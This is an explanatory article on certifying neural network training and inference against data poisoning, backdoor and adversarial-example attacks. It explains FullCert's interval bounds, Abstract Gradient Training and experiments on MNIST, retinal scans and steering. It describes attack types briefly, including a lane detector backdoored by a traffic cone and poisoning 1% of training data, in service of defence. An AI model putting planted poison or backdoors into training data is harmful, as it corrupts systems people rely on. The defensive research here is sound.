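# Deterministic certification of neural network training and inference, compared with probabilistic guarantees

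## What a certificate for training and inference states

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled examples, compares the network's output with each label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network makes predictions on new inputs. This stage is called inference. Someone who can alter the training examples or the new input can influence the prediction. A certificate is a proof that alterations up to a stated size cannot change the prediction.

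The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training samples. An early example, from 2008, is a spam filter that learns from incoming mail, including whatever the spammer chooses to send. An adversarial example requires no access to the training data. The attacker slightly changes an input that the finished model handles correctly, for instance by editing a malicious PDF until a malware detector lets it through. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later shows the model the same pattern. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-detection system that misreads the road markings when a traffic cone is in view and otherwise behaves normally. Such an attack may not need much data. The paper cites experiments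 in which poisoning 1% of the training set was enough to force chosen misclassifications.

Most defences are empirical, so engineers adopt them because they appear to work. Their record is poor. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) lists a series of published defences that later attacks broke, starting with defensive distillation in 2016. A certificate covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the changes that the proof allows for.

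### Training and prediction as one function

*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) treats training and inference as a single function that takes a training dataset and one test input and returns a predicted class. The training algorithm A turns a dataset D into weights θ = A(D), and the network f_θ uses those weights to classify the test input x. Poisoning changes the dataset, an adversarial example changes the test input, and a backdoor attack changes both. In all three cases, the question is whether the predicted class stays the same while the dataset and test input range over a stated set.

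Their definitions make that precise. Let D_train be the dataset that the defender holds, d a measure of distance between datasets and ε the attacker's budget. The family of permitted datasets is

𝒟 = { D : d(D, D_train) ≤ ε }

Training on each of these datasets gives a family of models:

ℱ = { f_θ : θ = A(D), D ∈ 𝒟 }

If the attacker cannot touch the test input, the prediction y at x is certified when

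f_θ(x) = y for every f_θ in ℱ

This is the training-only condition. For the end-to-end condition, let S be the set of all test inputs x′ within a second budget ε′ of x. The requirement is then

f_θ(x′) = y for every f_θ in ℱ and every x′ in S

Setting ε to zero leaves a single model and gives ordinary certification against adversarial examples. Setting ε′ to zero gives the training-only condition. Proving these two special cases separately does not prove the combined condition. The first proof shows that the clean model is right everywhere near x, and the second shows that every poisoned model is right at x itself. Both can hold while a poisoned model is right at x and wrong a short distance away, which is what a backdoor attack tries to produce.

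The definition is also useful to a defender whose data may already be poisoned. The distance is symmetric, so if the defender's dataset is within ε of the clean one, the clean one is within ε of the defender's dataset and belongs to 𝒟. A certificate computed from the defender's data then shows that a model trained on the clean data, which the defender never sees, would have made the same prediction.

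In *FullCert*, y is the correct label. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, require only that the prediction be the same as it would be without the attack. Their version suits a deployed model, where no one knows the correct label. It also allows a certified prediction to be wrong, because the proof rules out tampering as the cause of an error, but a badly trained model can make the same mistake with or without the attack.

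### What the attacker may change

A certificate is more useful when the family 𝒟 it covers is wider, so the threat model (the exact list of permitted changes) has to be stated first. Rose and Oprea define it with four numbers: how many training samples the attacker may corrupt, how much the features of each may change, how much each label may change, and how much the test input may change.

Threat models differ in how many training samples the attacker can alter. *FullCert* lets the attacker alter every sample by a tiny amount. The threat model in *Abstract Gradient Training* can instead cap the number of altered samples at n, though the defender doesn't know which ones they are. Even a small cap allows a huge number of possible datasets. With 100 samples, two classes and up to five flipped labels, the attacker can choose among 79,375,496 datasets, and checking them one at a time would mean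 training that many networks. If the attacker can change features over a continuous range, the number is infinite.

The literature uses three distances to measure the size of a change. For an image, the ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that change, regardless of how much.

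| Altered image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23, 0.46, 0.80 (two pixels shift) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| 0.21, 0.51, 0.81 (every pixel shifts slightly) | 0.01 | about 0.017 | 3 |
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.00 (one pixel goes black) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 allows the faint overall shift but not the black pixel, and an ℓ0 budget of one pixel does the opposite, so certificates that use different distances often have no common scale. Guarantees for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 can be converted into each other, but the converted guarantee covers fewer changes. No single pixel can change by more than the ℓ2 distance for the whole image, so a proof for ℓ∞ changes up to r also covers ℓ2 changes up to r. A proof for ℓ2 changes up to r covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r divided by the square root of the number of features, which is 28 for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

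The attacker's budget for changing labels is separate from the budget for changing features. A clean-label attack changes only features, and a label-flipping attack changes only labels. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) obtain both from one general budget by setting the label part to zero for clean-label attacks and the feature part to zero for label-flipping attacks.

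The attacker may also be able to add or remove whole samples. *Abstract Gradient Training* treats removal separately, partly because the same mathematics can show whether a prediction would change if some people withdrew their data, which is a question from privacy law. Replacement is a broader case, in which the attacker swaps up to n samples for the same number of others, related or not. The proof still needs some limit on the new points, such as the valid range of pixel values, because an arbitrarily large input could change the weights by an arbitrarily large amount. Replacement keeps the dataset the same size. Rose and Oprea's attacker can't insert or delete samples either, but some of the voting methods described in a later section allow the size to change.

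*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) lets 𝒟 be any set of datasets that a list of arithmetic and logical constraints can describe, so a threat model need not be defined by distances or counts. In one of its cases, some respondents to a health survey declined to answer questions on mental health, and the threat model lets each missing answer take any valid value. The certificate has the same form even though nobody is attacking the survey, and a statistician would also want to know whether the missing answers could change the result.

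A proof that covers a wider threat model also covers the narrower ones within it, but a wider 𝒟 contains more models, and fewer predictions hold for all of them. For example, an attacker who may replace ten samples can also flip ten labels, so a certificate for replacement covers the flips. But a prediction that withstands ten flipped labels may well fail under ten replacements. Someone who certifies only against replacement then gets no certificate for that prediction, even if mislabelled data was their only concern.

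Threat models in this literature usually place no limit on the attacker's knowledge. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the training data, the training settings and the weights at every step, and who can adapt the poison to them. But the attacker can change only the data. Editing the training code or tampering with the weights directly is outside these threat models, although NIST lists both as real capabilities. The deterministic bounds on a training run also apply only to a fixed random seed and data order.

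### Sound, complete, and how researchers report results

A method is sound if it never certifies a property that is false, and complete if it certifies every property that is true. A certifier that always returns "not certified" is sound, so soundness alone does not make a method useful.

Certification can be framed as an optimisation problem. For a given test input, let J be the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the right one, so that the prediction is correct when J is negative. The attacker chooses a permitted dataset to make J as large as possible. Suppose the maximum is −0.3, so no attack succeeds. A method that computes this maximum exactly is both sound and complete. A method that needs less computation gives an upper bound on the maximum. If the bound is −0.1, the certificate is valid. If the bound is +0.2, the method is incomplete, because it fails to certify a prediction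 that is safe. Running actual attacks gives a lower bound on the maximum, which can show that a prediction is not robust but cannot prove that it is.

When an incomplete method returns no certificate, either a real attack exists or the bound is too loose, and the output doesn't show which. Nearly all certifiers for neural network training are incomplete. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues present theirs as the first sound and complete method for models trained by gradient descent, and they demonstrate it on small linear models. *Abstract Gradient Training* reserves "verification" for sound and complete methods and uses "certification" for sound but incomplete ones. Other papers use the two words interchangeably.

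Results are usually summarized as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certifier's proof succeeds. If a model classifies 180 of 200 test images correctly and the certifier succeeds on 130 of those, the certified accuracy is 65%. Accuracy on the 200 images then stays at 65% or above under any permitted attack. The figure applies only to one threat model and cannot rise as the attacker's budget grows.

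This floor is lower than it needs to be, even if every individual certificate is exact, because each certificate lets the attacker pick the worst dataset for that one test input. A real attacker has to use a single poisoned dataset for all 200 images. The per-input figure is right for an attacker targeting one particular prediction, but pessimistic for one trying to lower overall accuracy. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues can address the second attacker by making J the total number of test errors.

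A certified radius is the largest budget for which one prediction keeps its certificate. Most papers on poisoning report it for one kind of budget, such as the number of corrupted samples. Rose and Oprea object that different budgets interact. A prediction might tolerate faint changes to fifty samples or drastic changes to three, and a single radius can't express both limits. Rose and Oprea therefore study the whole region of budget combinations for which the prediction holds.

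### Deterministic and probabilistic certificates

A deterministic certificate rests on a calculation with no random sampling, so the property holds if the proof is correct and the computer carries out the calculation correctly. A probabilistic certificate rests on an estimate from random samples, so an unlucky draw can certify a prediction that an attacker could change. *SoK*, a survey by Li, Xie and Li (2020), formally distinguishes the two only by how they treat a prediction that is not robust. A deterministic method always declines to certify it, while a probabilistic method declines with probability at least 1 − α, where α is a small number that the user sets in advance.

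With α at 0.1%, a thousand fragile predictions would yield at most about one false certificate on average. The chance of error comes from the certifier's own sampling. No permitted attack works against an input with a valid certificate, while some permitted attack works every time if the certificate is false, so 0.1% is not an attacker's chance of success against each certified input. For many uses a 0.1% chance of error is negligible, and more samples can lower it but require more computation.

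Some work uses "probabilistic" in a different sense. *PROVEN* (2018) certifies the probability that a prediction stays the same when noise from a known distribution disturbs the input. This is easier than certifying against an adversary who chooses the worst-case disturbance, and the gain is correspondingly large. *PROVEN* reports up to around 75% better robustness certification than the worst-case method CROWN, with confidence of at least 99.99%. This result is informative about sensor noise, but it does not guarantee robustness against someone who searches for the one bad input in ten thousand.

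Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a method is deterministic or probabilistic. In a table of known poisoning certificates in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) list one smoothing method for flipped labels as deterministic. *FullCert* classifies the same method as probabilistic. Gosch and colleagues' own certificate is also borderline. It is calculated without sampling, but it applies exactly only to infinitely wide networks and holds with high probability for networks of finite width.

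### Why exact certification is hard

Even when the attacker cannot alter the training data, exact answers take a lot of computation. For the common ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, Marro and Lombardi show that finding an adversarial example is NP-complete and that proving none exists is coNP-complete. (Papers often shorten this to "verification is NP-complete".) Anyone can check a claimed attack by running the network once on the altered input, but nobody knows of an equally short proof that no attack exists. The worst-case running time of the exact methods in Li and colleagues' survey grows exponentially with the number of units. Approximation is limited too, because unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius.

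End-to-end certification includes this problem as the special case where the attacker does not change the training data, so it cannot be easier. How much harder it is in theory seems less settled than the literature suggests. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz et al.) reports that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, citing Marro and Lombardi. Σ₂ᵖ consists of the problems that would be in NP given a device that answered any NP question in a single step. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly larger.

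The cited theorem, by Marro and Lombardi, concerns the task of finding weights that make a network robust at a given input. The question is whether there is a set of weights such that the prediction holds for every permitted test input, and the extra difficulty comes from the switch between "there is" and "for every". Certification against poisoning involves only "for every", since the prediction must hold for every permitted dataset and every permitted test input. When training is a fixed procedure that runs in polynomial time, anyone can check a claimed poisoning attack by training again on the poisoned data and looking at the result, so the search for an attack is in NP. A more general theorem in the same paper, on attacks against any polynomial-time classifier, leads to the same conclusion when training and prediction are treated as one classifier. The Σ₂ᵖ claim therefore does not follow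 from its source for ordinary training runs of fixed length.

It might still hold if training meant finding the exact minimum of the loss rather than running a set number of steps. Gosch and colleagues describe poisoning this way, as a bilevel problem in which the attacker's optimisation contains the learner's. They point out that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when both levels are linear.

Whatever the right complexity class, training is much harder to certify in practice than inference, and *FullCert* gives two reasons. First, an attacker can change many training samples together, and their effects can reinforce each other. Second, the computation is far longer. A prediction takes one forward pass, while a training run of ten passes over 1,000 samples takes 10,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Each update also starts from weights that the earlier poison has already shifted,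 so when a layer multiplies weights by inputs, both are uncertain, whereas a test-time certifier has to handle uncertainty only in the inputs.

### Two meanings of "certified training"

In much of the literature, "certified training" (or "robust training") means training a network so that a certifier can easily prove afterwards that its predictions are stable when test inputs are changed. A common technique computes bounds on the network's output around each training sample and penalises the network when those bounds are loose or include a wrong answer.

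Such a procedure assumes that the training data is correct. If an attacker has relabelled a group of stop signs as speed-limit signs, the procedure will fit the false labels and may well produce a network that provably gives a stop sign the same wrong class under every small change. In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz warn against confusing this kind of training with proving what a training run could have produced from tampered data, but the title of their later paper, *MIBP-Cert*, uses "certified training" for the second.

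## Bounding every weight the training run could reach

Nobody can train a separate network on every permitted dataset, but a certifier can run the training once with intervals in place of numbers. Each training feature becomes an interval containing every value the attacker could give it. Everything that depends on the features also becomes an interval, including the weights after the first update. The weight intervals at the end of training are called parameter bounds, and they give a lower and an upper limit for each weight that hold for every permitted dataset.

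Parameter bounds replace a search over datasets with a search over weights. Write J(θ) for the attacker's objective from the previous section, evaluated at weights θ, and [θ_L, θ_U] for the bounds. Then

max of J(A(D)) over D in 𝒟 ≤ max of J(θ) over θ in [θ_L, θ_U]

because the bounds contain every θ = A(D). They usually contain many other weights too, so the right-hand side can be much larger than the left. Most of the difficulty lies in keeping that excess small.

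FullCert, by Lorenz and colleagues, bounds the weights using an idea from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving facts about computer programs. It unrolls training into a sequence of elementary operations (layers, loss, gradients, updates). For each operation g, it defines a version G that takes a set of inputs and returns a set containing g(u) for every u in the input set. G may also return values that g never produces. These extra values loosen the final bounds but can't make them false, so the whole computation is sound if every G is.

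The sets could have many shapes. Lorenz and colleagues choose intervals partly for speed and partly because intervals are easy to multiply, and every layer has to multiply uncertain weights by uncertain inputs. This multiplication is much more complicated with more precise shapes, such as general polytopes (solids with flat faces).

### One bounded training step

An interval has a centre m and a radius r, which is half its width. A budget of ε turns a feature x into the interval with centre x and radius ε. When a layer multiplies an interval matrix A by an interval matrix B, FullCert computes the product C with a rule from Siegfried Rump's work on interval arithmetic. The centre of C is the product of the two centres, and its radius is

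r_C = r_A |m_B| + (|m_A| + r_A) r_B

If a weight lies in [0.45, 0.55] and an input in [0.9, 1.1], Rump's rule gives their product a centre of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and a radius of 0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.105, so the interval is [0.395, 0.605]. Multiplying the ends in all four combinations gives the exact interval, [0.405, 0.605], which is slightly narrower. Rump's rule is less precise, but it needs only three ordinary matrix products, which graphics processors compute very quickly.

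The ReLU function never decreases, so FullCert applies it to both ends of the input interval. A unit with input in [−0.2, 0.5] gets the output interval [0, 0.5]. The derivative of ReLU is zero for negative inputs and one for positive inputs. This unit's input could be negative or positive, so its derivative interval is [0, 1].

The last layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of a class is lowest when its own score is at the lower limit and every other score is at the upper limit. Suppose the scores of two classes lie in [1, 2] and [0, 1]. The first class then has a probability of at least e¹/(e¹ + e¹) = 0.5 and at most e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Its score appears in both the numerator and the denominator and must have the same value in both. Bounding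 the numerator and denominator separately ignores this and gives limits of 0.27 and 1.99, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

FullCert works with the logarithm of the probability, since the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is minus the log-probability of the right class. With z_L and z_U for the limits on a score, the lower limit for class c is

log p_c ≥ z_L,c − log( exp(z_L,c) + sum of exp(z_U,i) over all other classes i )

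and the upper limit swaps L and U. Exponentials of scores above about 88 overflow the number format, so the implementation first subtracts the largest score in the formula. The two limits involve different scores and therefore need different offsets.

FullCert then bounds the gradients used in training. For cross-entropy, the gradient of the loss with respect to a class's score is that class's probability, minus one if it is the right class, so bounds on the probabilities give bounds on these gradients. Backpropagation computes the remaining gradients from the output back to the input, mostly by matrix multiplication. FullCert applies the same interval rules to these calculations to get lower and upper limits, g_L and g_U, on the gradient for each weight.

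The ordinary update subtracts the step size λ times the gradient. The largest possible new weight combines the largest old weight with the smallest gradient, and the smallest new weight does the reverse:

new interval = [θ_L − λ g_U, θ_U − λ g_L]

The next batch of samples starts from this interval.

### Two updates of a single weight

A model with one weight can show how the bounds go wrong. Let the model predict θx, with loss ½(θx − y)², so that the gradient is x(θx − y). The only training sample is x = 1, y = 1. The attacker can shift x by up to 0.1 but can't change y. Training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5. The calculation below multiplies the interval endpoints in all combinations instead of using Rump's rule, because this is easy for products this small.

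At the first update θ is exactly zero, so the gradient is x(0 − 1) = −x, which lies in [−1.1, −0.9]. The new weight is θ = 0.5x, which lies in [0.45, 0.55]. This interval is exact because an attacker can reach any value in it by choosing x.

The second update goes as follows:

- θx lies in [0.45 × 0.9, 0.55 × 1.1] = [0.405, 0.605]
- θx − 1 lies in [−0.595, −0.395]
- the gradient x(θx − 1) lies in [1.1 × (−0.595), 0.9 × (−0.395)] = [−0.6545, −0.3555]
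- the new θ lies in [0.45 + 0.5 × 0.3555, 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.6545] = [0.628, 0.877]

The upper limit of 0.877 combines numbers that require different values of x. The starting weight of 0.55 requires x = 1.1 at the first update, and the factor of 1.1 in the gradient also requires x = 1.1. But the error of −0.595 comes from 0.45 × 0.9 − 1, which requires x = 0.9 at both updates. The attacker must choose one value of x for the whole run, so no attack produces 0.877. The lower limit has the same defect with the two values swapped. Interval arithmetic lets x take a different value each time it appears, so after two updates the weights an attacker can reach span only about a fifth of the interval.

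### Why the interval never narrows

The subtraction in the update has another cost. When one interval is subtracted from another, their radii add:

new radius = old radius + λ × radius of the gradient

A radius can't be negative, so the weight interval never gets narrower during training. Ordinary gradient descent, by contrast, often brings different starting weights closer together. If two copies of the one-weight model start at 0.45 and 0.55, an update on the clean sample moves them to 0.725 and 0.775, halving the gap between them. Interval arithmetic on the same update, even without poisoning, gives [0.675, 0.825], which is 50% wider than the starting interval. The lower copy has a larger error and so makes a larger correction, but the interval rule pairs the lower weight with the upper copy's smaller correction.

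Further updates of the poisoned example show where this leads:

| Updates | Weight trained on clean data | Interval for the weight | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | [0.450, 0.550] | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.750 | [0.628, 0.877] | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.875 | [0.644, 1.117] | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.938 | [0.518, 1.348] | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.969 | [0.252, 1.642] | 1.389 |

The weight that fits the sample perfectly is 1/x, which lies between 0.909 and 1.111 depending on the attacker's choice. The lower limit rises for the first three updates, so even the worst case makes progress. After the third update, the interval contains all the optimal weights, and the lower limit falls from then on.

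Lorenz and colleagues derive this turning point in general, under simplifying assumptions: full-batch gradient descent, a single optimum θ* with no other point where the gradient vanishes, bounded gradients and a shrinking step size. They follow a standard convergence proof by Léon Bottou that tracks the squared distance to the optimum, h = (θ − θ*)². One update changes it by

−2λ(θ − θ*)∇J(θ) + λ²(∇J(θ))²

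The assumptions bound the second term, which comes from taking finite steps. The first term must be negative for training to make progress. This holds for a single weight on either side of the optimum, because the gradient always points away from the optimum, but it holds throughout an interval only if the whole interval lies on one side. If the optimum is inside, the product of the two intervals contains negative as well as positive values, and the proof of progress fails.

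The divergence that Lorenz and colleagues report at this point is in the algorithm's bounds. The ordinary training run inside them can still converge, as the clean column of the table shows. Their analysis also covers a hypothetical certifier with no over-approximation, which would converge if and only if gradient descent converges on every permitted dataset. So if an attacker can't stop training from converging, the divergence of the bounds is due entirely to the over-approximation.

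They conclude that training should use few updates, and small steps so that the interval approaches the optimum without containing it too early. These aims conflict, since smaller steps mean more updates. When they tested step sizes on a toy dataset with a budget of 0.01, certified accuracy was 71% at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% at 1, 74% at 5 and 72% at 10. They attribute the slight gain at larger steps to faster convergence. That may be right, but the differences are too small to confirm it. The test set had only 200 points, and in a separate experiment at the same budget, repeated runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

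### What FullCert certified

Lorenz and colleagues tested FullCert on two binary classification tasks. Two-Moons is a synthetic dataset of points that form two interleaved half circles in the plane, with 1,000 points for training. MNIST 1/7 contains the handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, with 9,831 training images and 1,938 test images. The default network had three layers and trained for at most 100 passes over the data. The certificates are end-to-end because they cover an attacker who can shift every feature of every training sample and of the test sample, by up to 0.001 on Two-Moons and 0.0001 on MNIST 1/7.

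When training started from random weights, FullCert reached a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on MNIST 1/7. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a certified accuracy of about 50% on either task because poisoning can't change its answers, so 60% is a small gain.

The MNIST budget is also tiny. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 39 times the budget. If an attacker has to save the poisoned images in that format, any change they make will be too large for the certificate to cover. The result shows that bounds can remain usable through a real training run on images, which was not certain beforehand, but it offers very little protection.

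Lorenz and colleagues pretrained models on 100 clean samples, stopped at various levels of accuracy, and then continued with bounded training on the full, possibly poisoned dataset. The closer a model was to the optimum when bounded training began, the higher its final certified accuracy. This fits the analysis above, because a model that starts near the optimum needs fewer updates and so accumulates less width. However, the certificate then depends on those 100 samples being clean. The bounded phase also added less as pretraining improved, until the final certified accuracy was about the same as the accuracy pretraining had already reached, which means most of it came from data the attacker couldn't touch.

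A separate experiment varied the budget on Two-Moons, using two-layer networks, no pretraining and ten random seeds per setting:

| Budget for each feature | Certified accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% ± 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% ± 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% ± 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% ± 14.8 |

At the largest budget, some starting weights led to runs whose bounds never settled, and the average fell below what always giving the same answer would score. At a budget of 0.001, the two-layer networks scored above the default three-layer network's 75%, as one would expect if each extra layer loosens the bounds. Width had a less regular effect. At a budget of 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 71.5% with 10 units per layer to 79% with 30, then dropped to 63% with 40. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that larger models fit better until the looser bounds outweigh the gain. Given the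 spread between seeds, the exact peak probably means little.

In theory, bounded training takes a constant factor more computation than ordinary training. PyTorch, the usual software for training networks, can't differentiate through intervals automatically, so Lorenz and colleagues wrote their own library, BoundFlow, which is less optimised. Training a two-layer network for 100 passes over Two-Moons took 7.6 seconds in BoundFlow, against 0.5 seconds in plain PyTorch. One pass over MNIST 1/7 took 2 seconds, against 0.38. These run times are manageable, and the main obstacle to using the method on anything larger is the looseness of the bounds.

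### When only some of the samples are poisoned

In many realistic cases the attacker controls only a few training samples, and a certifier that uses this fact can afford a larger change to each one than FullCert can. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, developed an algorithm for this case and called it Abstract Gradient Training. Their later paper of that name extends it. The algorithm runs alongside ordinary training and, for each batch, does the following:

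1. It bounds the network's output for each sample, given the current weight intervals.
2. It bounds each sample's gradient twice, once for the sample as it stands and once for the worst permitted alteration of it.
3. It combines these into bounds on the batch's average gradient, on the assumption that at most n samples in the batch are poisoned.
4. It updates the weight intervals with the same subtraction rule as FullCert.

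The third step is where the limit on the number of samples comes in. For one particular weight and a batch of b samples, let u_i be the upper limit on sample i's gradient if the attacker leaves the sample alone, and v_i the upper limit if the attacker alters it. Even u_i allows for earlier poisoning, because it has to hold for every weight in the current interval. The upper limit on the average gradient is

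(1/b) × ( sum of all u_i + sum of the n largest values of v_i − u_i )

and the lower limit follows in the same way from the n most negative changes.

The algorithm makes this choice separately for each weight. Suppose n is 1 and a batch has three samples. Altering them would raise the gradient for the first weight by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, and the gradient for the second weight by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2. The rule poisons the first sample to add 0.5 for the first weight, and the second sample to add 0.6 for the second weight. A real attacker could poison only one of these samples. In a network with thousands of weights, the bounds may assume that nearly every sample in the batch is poisoned for at least one weight. This keeps the calculation fast and sound but makes the bounds even wider.

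The count n applies to each batch, so the final bounds hold even if the attacker alters n samples in every batch. The guarantee for the dataset as a whole is weaker. Covering a given number of poisoned samples anywhere in the dataset requires setting n to that number, because they might all land in the same batch. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues point out that if the attacker doesn't know the data order, the poisoned samples are likely to be spread fairly evenly across batches. A smaller n is then enough with high probability, which makes the certificate probabilistic.

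If the attacker can insert arbitrary samples, Sosnin and colleagues limit the influence of each one by clipping every entry of each sample's gradient to the range from −κ to κ before averaging. An inserted sample can then add at most κ to the sum for any weight. To get the upper limit for a batch in which the attacker has replaced n samples, the algorithm substitutes κ for each of the n smallest upper limits. The certificate covers only models trained with the same clipping, so the defender has to change the training procedure.

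Both papers report that raising κ improves certified accuracy but harms ordinary accuracy. The formula suggests the opposite, because a larger κ gives each inserted sample more influence and restricts the clean samples less.

### Linear bounds with uncertain weights

For the first of the four steps, Sosnin and colleagues offer an alternative to plain intervals. Suppose two units in a network both output x, where x lies in [1, 2], and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is zero, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] because it treats the two units as unrelated. The CROWN algorithm, which certifies trained networks against adversarial examples, avoids this by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines and substituting these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the output has bounds that are linear functions of the input. Terms that cancel in the real network then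 mostly cancel in the bounds too.

Standard CROWN assumes that the weights are fixed numbers. To bound the output from above, it uses the upper line for a unit whose coefficient is positive and the lower line for one whose coefficient is negative. During bounded training, each coefficient is an interval. If that interval contains zero, neither line gives a valid upper bound for all its values, so Sosnin and colleagues replace the unit's line with a constant limit on its output. The result is still sound, but it no longer reflects how the unit's output depends on its input. This replacement will be needed more often as the weight intervals widen.

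Plain intervals are sometimes tighter than the linear bounds, because the two methods multiply interval matrices in opposite orders and the order affects the width of the result. On household electricity data, linear bounds gave narrower weight intervals for deeper networks, while plain intervals were sometimes narrower for shallow, wide ones. Sosnin and colleagues therefore compute both in their other experiments and keep the tighter limit for each quantity.

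The backward pass uses plain intervals because linear bounds on the softmax function can be orders of magnitude looser than the trivial bounds of 0 and 1. Linear bounds also require more computation as the network grows. For m layers of k units each, the computation per sample grows as m²k³ with linear bounds and as mk² with plain intervals.

### Removing data and protecting privacy

The same algorithm can bound the effect of deleting samples. With up to n removals, the average gradient for a weight is at most the average of the b − n largest upper limits in the batch. Removal gives tighter bounds than the other threat models because the algorithm needs only the gradients of existing samples, not those of hypothetical altered ones. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues compare the threat models on a two-moons dataset of 3,000 points. Removal left the smallest region without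 certificates, and replacement, the broadest threat model, gave the loosest bounds.

One use of these bounds is in machine unlearning, where people ask a company to erase the influence of their data. SISA, an existing approach, trains separate models on separate groups of users and takes the affected model offline for partial retraining when a request arrives. Parameter bounds that cover data removal can certify that a prediction would be the same after retraining without any n records, so the company could keep using that prediction until the retraining is done.

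Another use is differential privacy, which requires that a system's output be almost as likely if one person's record were different. Some systems achieve this by adding enough random noise to each prediction to cover the worst possible dataset. Bounds on the parameters that training could reach if records were replaced can show that a prediction is stable on the actual dataset. Sosnin and colleagues use this to justify adding less noise.

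### Results on electricity use, retinal scans and steering

Sosnin and colleagues tested their algorithm on larger problems than FullCert's, with these settings:

| Task | Weights trained with bounds | Batch size | Passes over the data | Seconds per update, with bounds / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | all | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 / 0.12 |
| MNIST digits | all | 60,000 | 3 | 1.6 / 1.1 |
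| Retinal scans | final dense layer | 6,000 | 2 | 0.96 / 0.10 |
| Steering angles | dense layers | 10,000 | 2 | 53 / 42 |

Both papers give the typical overhead as less than twice the time of ordinary training. The table supports this for MNIST and steering, and roughly for electricity, but bounded training on the retinal scans took almost ten times as long as ordinary training.

The experiments use very large batches and few updates to limit the widening described above. For MNIST, one batch holds all 60,000 training images, so three passes amount to three weight updates. The steering dataset has 31,573 images, which allows at most eight updates. The intervals widen less over fewer updates, and in a larger batch the n poisoned samples make up a smaller share of the average. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes than is typical.

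The electricity task is to predict household power consumption from 11 features, using about two million records. The main network had one hidden layer of 50 units, and the researchers tracked certified limits on its mean squared error throughout training. The limits remained informative even with n at 10,000, which allows the attacker to alter every record slightly. In other runs, the attacker could shift the features of 100 records per batch by up to 0.01. Wider and deeper networks had looser limits, and larger batches had tighter ones. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster but also loosened the limits faster. With about 200 updates, this is the longest of the four runs and the only one that trains a neural network from scratch on a roughly realistic schedule.

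In the medical experiment, the network classifies small retinal scans from the OCTMNIST dataset as normal or abnormal. It has two convolutional layers, of widths 16 and 32, and a dense layer of 100 units. Sosnin and colleagues first trained it without scans showing drusen, the rarest condition, using a method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. They then added scans with drusen, which the attacker might have poisoned, and retrained only the final dense layer.

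The natural benchmark is the model's accuracy before it saw any drusen scans. If certified accuracy falls below that level, the defender would have a better guarantee by leaving the new data out. When the attacker could change only labels, certified accuracy stayed above the benchmark until about 600 samples in each batch of 6,000 could be mislabelled. The limit was about 500 samples when the attacker could change only pixels, by up to 0.02. Both papers describe 600 mislabelled samples as 20% of the drusen scans, because these scans make up half of each batch. According to the 2024 paper's appendix, however, only 30% of each batch is new data, in which case 600 would be a third of the drusen scans.

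Certificates against backdoors were much weaker. In that test, the attacker could change the pixels of the training scans and the test scan by the same amount, and a change of 0.009 pushed certified accuracy below 50%. This happened even with no poisoned training data, so most of the weakness comes from certifying the finished network against changes to its input. Sosnin and colleagues note that a tighter method for that step would help.

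The driving experiment used PilotNet, a network that predicts a steering angle from a camera image. It has convolutional layers with 24, 36, 48 and 64 filters, followed by dense layers of 100, 50 and 10 units. The network was trained on five videos from a public self-driving dataset, and then its dense layers were retrained on a sixth video with difficult lighting, whose steering labels might be slightly wrong. Retraining improved the predictions on the new video. The certified limit on the error rose with the number of poisoned labels, at a rate that depended strongly on how wrong each label could be. In the illustrated case, up to 300 labels per batch could be off by 0.01.

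The medical and driving experiments both freeze the convolutional layers, and the certificate takes their weights as given. Poisoning of the pretraining data is therefore outside the threat model. That may be acceptable when a hospital trusts its old scans and doubts only the new ones. It is harder to accept for a model pretrained on data from the open internet, which is the 2024 paper's motivating case.

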